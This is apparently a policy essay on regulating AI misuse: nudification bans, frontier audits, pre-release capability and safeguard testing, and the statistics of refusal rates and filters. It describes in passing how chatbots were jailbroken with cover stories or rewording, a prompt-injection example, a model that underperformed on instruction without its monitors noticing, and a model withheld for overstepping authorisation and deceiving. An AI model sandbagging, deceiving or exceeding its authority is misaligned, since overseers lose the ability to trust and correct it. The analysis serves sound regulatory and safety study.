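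Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudification websites on the morning the ban began and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Bans seldom take full effect on the first day, so this is little evidence yet of whether enforcement will succeed. The sites' safeguards are more telling, since the main one was a checkbox or pop-up on which users confirm that they have consent.

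For a system intended to make intimate images, the recitals call for a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A checkbox can hardly be enough, because it records only what the uploader claims, and the uploader has a reason to lie.

Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a woman who does not exist, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it and six displayed a nude result, all without payment.

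The result is persuasive as a test of safeguards, but it does not quite prove a breach of the ban, because the law protects identifiable people and this woman was not identifiable. Using a photograph of a consenting volunteer would raise a similar problem, since consent makes the image lawful. A regulator would have to base its case on the checks the site failed to make. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either full access to how these companies process uploaded images, or a legal safe harbour for tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose.

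### Tests that can themselves be crimes

The difficulty is worse with CSAM, because making an image can be an offence whatever the motive. Under British law, a researcher who got a model to generate an indecent image of a child risked prosecution for making it. Developers and child-protection groups could study images that offenders had already produced, but they could not safely test whether a new model would produce more.

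In November 2025 the British government proposed to remove this obstacle through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment lets ministers authorise testers, who could include AI developers and organisations such as the IWF, to check whether a model can generate CSAM. The government said the change would also allow checks for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Parliament has since legislated for such testing, but the provision permits it without requiring developers to do it. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, had argued that testing should be compulsory.

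The EU's approach is less direct. The recitals to its ban accept that red teaming and evaluation can be legitimate uses of a system that makes CSAM, if the aim is to assess whether the system complies. But the exception depends on a defence under national law, and the regulation leaves member states free to prosecute under their own criminal codes, so a laboratory in one country could have a defence that a laboratory in another lacks. This gap is awkward because the ban in effect expects providers to test, and national legislators would have to close it.

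### Minnesota and the First Amendment

Minnesota's HF 1606, which took effect on August 1, 2026, was the first American state law to ban nudification technology itself. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), website operators, software developers and others may not let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part absent from the original photograph. Each violation can cost up to $500,000. The law applies before the image exists, which is earlier than the federal Take It Down Act applies.

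xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech that the US Constitution protects. In September a federal judge, Donovan Frank, refused to suspend the law while the case went on. Frank found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and had waited too long to ask for emergency relief. On October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis granted xAI's request and put the law on hold for now.

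Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional. Frank's reasons concerned harm and delay, and the appeals court's order is temporary. It does suggest that a direct ban on a tool is more open to legal challenge in the United States than a law against fraud or sharing intimate images.

The two sides also disagree about Grok. xAI told the court that its Grok Imagine tool has "rigorous protections" against nude images of real people, and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them. Minnesota says it passed the law because of a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine. If xAI is right about its protections, the law should rarely affect what its users see. But even good protections can fail occasionally, as Mindgard's trick showed in July, and a few hundred failures at $500,000 each would ruin most firms.

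The EU's wording requires a general tool to have reasonable and adequate safeguards, so a single clever jailbreak need not put the provider in breach. This makes the rule easier to defend but harder to apply. An investigator can establish in an afternoon that a tool produced a nude, but showing that the company's precautions fell short would require evidence about its safeguards and those used across the industry.

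### Audits that include fraud

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that would extend the frontier laws' mechanisms to present harms. Independent auditors with access to confidential information would examine the companies that build the most capable AI. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Misuse expressly includes fraud, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The auditors would verify each company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable law and industry best practice.

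This proposal would cover much more than the FRONTIER Act's assessors would, and it is one of the few of its kind that deals with fraud. An auditor could ask how a company detects customers who run romance scams, how many accounts it has closed, and whether its chatbot still writes the scammer's messages when the request includes a cover story. These questions don't require a precise rule for separating fraudulent emails from honest ones.

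Brundage and colleagues compare existing rules with their list. They judge that SB 53 and RAISE partly cover misuse and do not cover social harms, and that the EU's code of practice fully covers misuse. The rating for the code looks generous, because the code requires little on sexual images and fraud.

The most useful part of the proposal for present harms is that it calls for auditing the whole company. Auditors can be right about a model and still be wrong about the product, because a company can change the filters, instructions or tools around a model without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Grok's image editor is a good example, since the danger came from putting an editing tool under every photograph on a social network. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want new releases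 and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews, with automated monitoring in between.

Most outside assessments now examine a model at a single point in time, and assessors seldom examine platform-level controls. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Even at the lower levels, auditors who must cover everything from pathogens to romance scams would need very different kinds of expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract, which is sensible but costs money. Someone would also have to decide how to divide the hours, and defenders of narrow laws could fairly worry that frequent small problems would take time away from rare large ones.

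### Overbreadth, cost and reach

The most common objection to all these rules is that they also cover legitimate uses. Doctors use realistic images of bodies, shops let customers try on clothes virtually, and artists paint nudes. The EU's recitals address most of these cases by exempting consensual images, unrealistic art and pictures of people who do not exist, and by allowing some medical use on patients who cannot consent. A cautious provider may still block all these uses, since it earns little from nudes and a mistake could be expensive.

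Two groups that are not allies of the AI industry raised a related worry about open-weight models. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, warned that the proposed ban could affect whether open-source general-purpose models were legal. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a digital rights group, supported a targeted ban but argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for third parties' misuse or jailbreaks, so long as their systems do not explicitly facilitate such deepfakes. Koever reports that AlgorithmWatch feared stricter liability would hinder free research and leave the market to a few large companies.

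The final text gives these groups some of what they wanted. It excuses a provider when producing the prohibited result takes significant technical modification, and it lets the method of release affect which corrections are reasonable. According to Koever, someone who strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. But providers must plan for jailbreaks they could reasonably foresee, which is stricter than AlgorithmWatch wanted.

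Cost is a stronger objection to a broad rule than to a narrow one, because narrow laws cover only a few companies, which can be assumed to be rich. A small firm that sells a photo editor may have no one who knows how to attack a safety filter. But it can buy access to a larger company's model and rely partly on that company's safeguards, though it remains responsible for its own product. Under the recitals, its measures also need only be reasonable for the specific system.

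The EU softens the fines for small firms too. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most firms and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A start-up with sales of €2 million would risk at most €140,000. But a nudification business is often a small firm as well. One with sales of €10 million could be fined no more than €700,000, which its owners might treat as a cost of doing business. This limit matters less if the regulator can also get the service taken off the market.

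That depends on finding someone to act against, which is where I think release rules are weakest. They work best on companies that regulators can find and that can change their products, such as xAI, but many tools have no such company behind them. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The study found that seven of nine leading image tools there would undress a woman when plainly asked, and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudification sites sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

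Regulators can still put pressure on the companies that serve such a site. The sites Mantzarlis examined relied on Cloudflare and Google to operate, and the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. Those firms have offices and lawyers in Europe, and they don't have to test an AI model to stop serving a customer that sells fake nudes.

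## What pre-release tests can show

A rule on release, narrow or broad, is only as good as the testing it relies on. Developers' most complete testing procedure is for biological weapons, where the main problem is finding out whether a model gives people a skill they lack.

### From threat to decision

Each step of the procedure appears in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's public account of how it tested the model.

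Testers start with a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause the harm, what they want to do and what help they would need. Anthropic uses two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In one, someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes a known weapon. In the other, a moderately funded team with expert support makes a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

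Testers next evaluate the model's capabilities, using a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. They give it search tools and rewrite prompts that fail. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists tried to plan a weapon with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

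Testers then measure the marginal risk by comparing these results with what people can do without the model. In one trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve of them used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than the internet group, but no participant produced a complete protocol.

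The trial also shows how imprecise such comparisons are. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 failures, while ten who had used the still older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 is unlikely to be better at virology. Its users had four days to fit in their 16 hours of work, while the others had three. With groups this small, a few strong or weak participants can also move the average.

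A safeguard test comes next, with the model's refusals back in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two versions of this test for a model released in September. In the simpler version, other AI models write a fixed set of disguised requests about biology, violence and hacking. Half come from an attacking model that wasn't used in GPT-6 Astra's training, so GPT-6 Astra can't do well on them just because it has seen that attacker's tricks before. In the harder version, the attacker reads each answer and changes its approach, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt. OpenAI runs both tests without the filters used in the finished product, so the results cover only one layer of protection.

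Testers also need a threshold that separates a worrying result from a reassuring one. Anthropic would have called the virology trial notable if people using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but they averaged 4.3. On two long automated virology tasks, however, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the company's threshold of 0.80. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the level of the more extreme scenario and that it was hard to be confident about the less extreme one. It applied strong safeguards for both known weapons and the doubtful cases around them.

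Finally, managers decide whether to release the model, restrict it or withhold it. Anthropic judged that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use Mythos Preview, but it restricted the model because of the results of the hacking tests.

### Why weapons suit the method

A capability evaluation can sometimes be enough to rule out a misuse. If a model cannot help with a weapon, disguising the request makes no difference. This works only where the skill is scarce, as it is in virology. There would be little point in testing whether people with chatbots are better than people without them at writing a plausible message from a bank, because that skill is common.

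Few people want to build a biological weapon and even fewer have a laboratory, so testers can study a small number of plausible attackers in detail. A single successful attack could kill thousands, which justifies paying specialists for days of work and adding safeguards even when the results are ambiguous. Those safeguards inconvenience few customers, and Anthropic can grant exemptions to researchers who need them. By contrast, fraudsters are numerous, need little from any one answer, and ask for much the same text as honest office workers.

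Nudification falls between these cases. A comparison with people working without AI would show a very large effect, because few schoolchildren could make a realistic fake nude by hand. But it is already well known that image models can make them, so the safeguard test is still more useful.

Even for weapons, a poor score does not prove that a model lacks the skill. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's results on hacking tasks kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could generate, so their scores are minimums. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This result weakens any argument based on what a model failed to do, although it came from an artificial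 set-up and OpenAI does not report that the model deliberately underperformed on its ordinary tests.

### Results that changed a release

Anthropic based its hacking tests of Mythos Preview on a practical threat, that an attacker could find and exploit flaws unknown to the software maker. In one test, which it ran 250 times, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, whereas Opus 4.6 had managed such attacks only twice in several hundred earlier attempts.

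Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes depended on the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed those and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so an attack that succeeded there would not necessarily have worked against someone's computer.

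In a test closer to a real attack, outside testers found that Mythos Preview broke through a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's policy on catastrophic risk did not require this. So the best-known restriction of 2026 was a choice the company made after a test, not the result of a threshold it had committed to follow. Anthropic has since released more capable models, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards it says are designed to block risky requests that could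 serve either attack or defence.

OpenAI had a formal threshold for "critical" hacking abilities, but it released a model that met it. In August the company told reporters that it could not rule out such abilities in GPT-6 Astra, expanded its tests, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported. It then concluded that the model did meet the threshold, and released it on September 3 with extra protections. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a staged launch, with selected organisations first and the strongest hacking abilities reserved for trusted testers.

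OpenAI had planned to put an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release in late September for reasons that had little to do with weapons or hacking. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on staying within what a user had authorised and on describing the work it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of these points. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw high levels of deception.

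An agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files or pay a bill that nobody approved. Most such harms would be far too small for the narrow laws to cover, but they were enough for OpenAI to stop this release. OpenAI gave up only an update, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, but the decision still shows that a developer can withhold a model over harms of ordinary size.

It also suggests that when nobody can agree on an acceptable number of failures, the threshold could be to do at least as well as the previous model. A developer could already apply this to scam requests, but a poor first model would set a low standard for later ones.

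OpenAI has also held back a product over sexual content, though it is less clear what role testing played. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that the company indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT in March. Its age checks made too many errors, advisers worried about users' mental health, and the company wanted to concentrate on other business. Tests before launch can measure such errors well. However, the feature was for consensual adult conversation, and the decision did not concern sexual images of real people.

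### Elections, fraud and sexual content in developers' tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on a present harm. The company's testers wrote 300 harmful requests, such as asking for election misinformation, and paired them with 300 legitimate ones, such as asking for campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, which implies one mistake in 600.

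The models did worse in simulated longer conversations, where a user built a campaign of fake personas and invented content step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Someone running a real influence operation would be more likely to work this way than to ask for misinformation outright, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to how the models would handle a determined user. Anthropic also monitors accounts after release.

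Anthropic also tested whether a model could plan and run such a campaign without human prompting. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and other obstacles. One of the two scenarios was a campaign of fake grassroots accounts meant to discourage people from voting. Without safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic thinks they would still have needed substantial human direction. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task.

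Online disinformation campaigns are one present harm for which a capability evaluation is worth running. Writing a false post takes no special skill, but keeping hundreds of convincing accounts active for weeks takes a lot of labour, and a model that can do it alone gives small groups labour they lack. The tests cover only the text and management of a campaign, so they can't show whether another company's product will clone a candidate's voice.

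OpenAI publishes less on fraud. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when asked to commit fraud using tools such as a web browser, but gives no figure. The system card reports improvement in tests for users under 18 on sexual content and five other subjects, including eating disorders and self-harm. Those tests concern what a teenager might see in a conversation with ChatGPT, so a good result would not show whether an image tool blocks a nude image of that teenager.

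OpenAI also builds many of its tests from difficult conversations with real users, choosing cases that its earlier models handled badly. This is a sensible way to compare two models, because both would get nearly perfect scores on easy questions. But the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A reader can't multiply them by the number of ChatGPT users to estimate how many people get help with a scam.

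One of the clearest improvements is in resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. For example, a fraudster might put text on a web page telling a shopping agent to send money elsewhere. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. Attacks therefore succeeded about one-eighteenth as often, but an attacker who made a million similar attempts would still succeed about 2,100 times.

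None of these election or fraud results has a published threshold that would stop a release. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, Fortune, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, which removed one possible basis for such a threshold. The article also quotes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that writes its own thresholds can change them, and it has the most reason to do so when a competitor is ahead.

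### Tests of products already on sale

Journalists and consumer groups have run much simpler safeguard tests on released products. Any of the companies involved could have run the same tests before launch.

In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, tried to clone a voice with six commercial products, using publicly available audio and without showing that the speaker had agreed. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, had no technical check on consent and only asked the user to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI made unauthorised cloning harder. Six products are too few to describe the whole market, but a single successful attempt is enough to reveal this fault in a product, because a fraudster could tick the same box every time.

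Later that year, Reuters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing, to test whether six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) would help write fraudulent emails aimed at older people. Chatbots that refused at first often complied after mild persuasion or a simple cover story, such as that the user was a researcher or writing a novel. The reporters then sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link.

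The exercise showed that the safeguards of the time were easy to bypass. It was not designed to measure how often each chatbot failed, and all six companies have since replaced their models. To measure that rate, a developer would have to run the same cover stories thousands of times, mixing in honest requests to see how many the chatbot blocked by mistake.

In October 2025, the rating company NewsGuard gave 20 false news claims to Sora 2, then OpenAI's video generator. Sora 2 made videos supporting 16 of them, 11 on the first attempt. With so few claims tested, the rate for similar claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, but even 58% would be a clear failure if the aim was to block such videos.

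The aim is harder to agree on for video than for voice cloning. A video that makes a false claim may be satire, and one that shows no real person may not be a deepfake. Someone has to decide which videos the product should refuse, just as xAI's testers would have needed a rule on bikini edits.

### Removing the ability before training

Refusals and filters leave the ability in the model and try to stop people from using it. A developer can also try to keep the model from acquiring the ability by removing certain material from its training data. This has to happen before release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It also has to happen mostly before training, because retraining a large model would cost far more than adding a filter.

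The best results concern biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models did about as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biological text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail after much less further training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool.

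Filtering training data also helps prevent models from generating sexual images of children, but deleting the illegal images is not enough. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Removing them spares the victims further use of their images. But a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may still combine the two, so developers who want to prevent this need to keep one or the other out of the training data.

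Image generators are also easier to retrain than the biology results might suggest. The IWF found that offenders can teach a model a particular child's likeness from about 20 pictures. The look of a face or body is a visual pattern that a model can probably learn from a few examples, whereas virology involves a lot of connected knowledge. Filtering should therefore do more to stop casual users of open-weight models than determined ones.

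Filtering training data does almost nothing to prevent fraud, because a model learns to write a convincing message from a bank by reading ordinary correspondence. If a developer removed all of that correspondence, the model would be poor at office work.

### What a clean result leaves open

For harms that filtering can't prevent, the risk depends on how often the safeguards fail. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 harmful requests and it refuses every one. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that gives no failures at least 5% of the time is roughly 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

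| Harmful test requests, all refused | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with one million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number could be much lower than the figure in the last column, or zero. Anthropic's 300 harmful election requests belong in the top row, so even a perfect score on them cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

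The bound holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Suppose that 1% of real requests use a disguise that the testers never thought of, and that it works half the time. A million requests a day would then produce about 5,000 failures, however many ordinary requests the model had refused in testing. More test prompts of the same kind would not reveal the problem, so a smaller test with inventive attackers can be more useful than a huge one without them.

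A second layer of protection helps. If a filter caught 99% of what the model let through, 300 failures would become three. That assumes the filter and the model fail independently, but a cover story that gets past one may well get past the other. Users can also try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.03%, someone using a script would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 2,300 attempts, unless the company closed the account first.

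Whether 300 failures a day is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for phishing emails, because criminals already send them in enormous numbers, and a scammer who is refused can write the message by hand or use another model. A spam filter, a bank or a suspicious recipient may still stop the fraud. A stricter chatbot would also wrongly refuse more ordinary requests. If it refused one in a thousand of 100 million ordinary writing requests a day, it would block 100,000 of them to prevent at most 300 phishing emails.

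Very few requests about biological weapons come from people who could act on the answer, so the number of requests is a poor starting point for judging the risk. Such a person would also need many correct answers in a row. Participants in Anthropic's virology trial had hours of help from a model without safeguards, and their protocols still contained about four critical failures on average. A single safeguard failure in the released product would provide much less help. These findings will become less reassuring as models improve, and one successful attack would do far more harm than even a large number of phishing emails.

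When a model produces a sexual image of a child, the harm is already done, and no bank or spam filter can then protect the child it shows. At 300 a day, there would be about 110,000 such images a year, compared with the 8,029 AI-made images and videos that IWF analysts identified in 2025. Since a developer loses no lawful business by refusing these requests, it can block anything that comes close and accept many false alarms. To show by testing alone that a million requests a day would produce no more than one such image, testers would need about three million attempts that produced none, and in some countries they could be prosecuted if even one attempt produced an image.

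## What pre-release tests cannot address, and the case for regulating uses instead

Testers learn only how a model responds, no matter how many requests they send. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that most misuse depends on what a person does with the response, which testers can't see. If they are right, governments should focus less on what developers release and more on the places where criminals use it.

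### The use-based view

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses phishing as its main example. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that reminds an employee of an urgent deadline and tells her to open a link. A real colleague might send the same email. If the email is fraudulent, the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the chatbot never receives. To be sure that a chatbot never writes phishing emails, its developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails.

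Disinformation can work in much the same way. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

Their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes an attack that involves scanning social media for personal details, choosing targets, writing to them, and using the passwords they give away. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. Reading public profiles and writing persuasive messages are ordinary office work, though the claim is hard to accept for using stolen passwords. The attacker's own software connects the steps, so the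 model may never receive a request that reveals the plan. A developer could give the model much more information about each user to help it judge intent, but that would create a store of personal data that others could steal.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where an attack reaches its victim. For phishing, these include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They still see some value in teaching models to refuse, because it gets in the way of casual offenders. They would also keep testing models before release. They think any model can be misused, so instead of checking whether misuse is possible, testers should find out how far an attacker could get with the model and warn the people who have to defend against the attack.

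They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer can be better off not knowing what its model can do. If a company finds its model giving out dangerous information, it can train the model to refuse. But if it finds that the model is excellent at running phishing campaigns, it may have no fix, and would then be releasing a tool that it knew criminals could use.

Even so, the 2024 essay argues that developers should bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the good ones, but that the law has no way to make them do so. It suggests starting with standards for monitoring and reporting misuse that would apply to anyone who hosts a model.

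### The White House framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published on March 20, would protect developers more. It would bar states from penalising an AI developer for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving its models. States also could not regulate AI development, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI.

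States would keep their general laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers, and could enforce them against developers as well as users. The White House also asks Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI impersonation scams aimed at older people and other vulnerable groups. It opposes a new federal AI regulator and prefers to rely on existing agencies that know their sectors. It does want some product requirements. AI services that minors are likely to use would need a way to establish users' ages, such as a parent's confirmation, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

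The rule on third parties would matter most for state laws on sexual images. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images and found that only five explicitly deal with technology companies. The rest deal with the people who make, request or share the images. The count may be slightly low because it leaves out California's AB 621, which lets victims sue such companies.

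One of the five laws, from Arkansas, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone has used to make a deepfake, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. A developer would argue that this penalizes it for a customer's conduct. Arkansas could reply that it was punishing the company's own carelessness, but I think the developer would have the better argument, because the case arises only if a third party makes a deepfake. A Tennessee law makes it an offence to knowingly produce or distribute tools designed to make prohibited sexual material. That law would be easier to defend because it depends on the toolmaker's own purpose, although a developer could still say that it regulates development.

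*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the limits on states broad and unclear. It asks whether the protection for activity that is lawful without AI is meant to stop states from requiring AI systems to refuse harmful prompts. Writing a persuasive email is lawful, so a state that required chatbots to refuse requests for suspicious emails could face the objection that it was restricting protected activity.

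Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said in EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) that the White House's AI framework put corporate interests ahead of the public's. People worried about catastrophe were also unhappy. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports that the framework does not address the most catastrophic risks, such as AI agents that escape control. Its closest provision is a request that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers.

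The White House and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the law should focus on misuse where it happens. But Narayanan and Kapoor want public investment in defences and a way to make developers share the cost, whereas the White House framework's main proposal on fraud is more policing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) cites an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams. A law that applies only to users will achieve little if the police cannot find them.

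### Honest and fraudulent requests look alike

Field studies support the claim that everything fraudsters need from a model is also something honest users want. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The tool searched the web for information about a person, wrote a profile and composed an email based on it. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly divided them into four groups.

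| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written and sent by the AI tool | 54% |
| AI tool with human help | 56% |

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true gap between the AI and the experts could be as much as 28 percentage points in either's favor, but the gap between the AI emails and the ordinary phishing is too large to be chance. The experts also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person, so the comparison is better evidence about cost than about skill.

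The models never refused to collect information on the targets. They sometimes declined to write the emails, but the researchers got past this with simple rewording. To avoid suspicion, the researchers had told participants to expect targeted marketing emails. The deception worked because scam emails and targeted marketing emails are so similar.

More recent work suggests that these emails are effective because they are personal. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI emails that drew on people's public social media posts as somewhat more realistic than a comparison set of phishing emails, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.77. Across 35 AI emails, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion. A good salesperson would look up the same information that makes a phishing email personal.

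Romance scams are harder still for a model to detect, because most of the conversation is friendly. Gressel and colleagues study romance-baiting, an investment scam that begins with weeks of friendship or romance. They asked 22 volunteers to exchange messages for a week with two new acquaintances. The volunteers did not know that one was a person and the other an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the AI and four for the human, and the volunteers also reported more trust in the AI.

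The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and they recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. Still, almost half the volunteers trusted the AI enough to do as it asked, and the experiment did not require it to write anything a considerate friend would not write.

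Gressel and colleagues then ran three companies' content filters on several types of simulated conversation, with 250 of each type, all written by an AI model. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which are full of threats and urgency, but only 2% of romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations. Both filters flagged these conversations for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's, for example, classed a teasing compliment as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters missed every tax scam, as might be expected of filters designed to catch abusive language. The conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so a filter given the whole scam might do better.

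A developer could test for one of the study's findings before release. The researchers told models from three companies to pose as a human, then asked them in five ways whether they were AI. In 300 attempts, no model disclosed that it was. A developer could run the same questions in an afternoon and train the model to answer truthfully. This would make a fully automated romance scam harder to run on a commercial model, but it would not affect a scammer who copies the chatbot's text into a messaging app by hand, because the victim's question would never reach the model.

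### Why an accurate filter gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are fraudulent. A filter catches 99% of the fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 99 fraudulent requests, but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only about 1% of the 10,098 requests it flags are fraudulent.

If the company refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 100 honest customers for each fraudster. Having staff check the alarms instead would take about 337 hours, at two minutes per alarm. For even half the alarms to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one honest request in 10,000.

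The proportion of harmful requests makes an enormous difference. The table applies the same filter to three cases.

| Harmful requests per million | Harmful requests stopped | Honest requests flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

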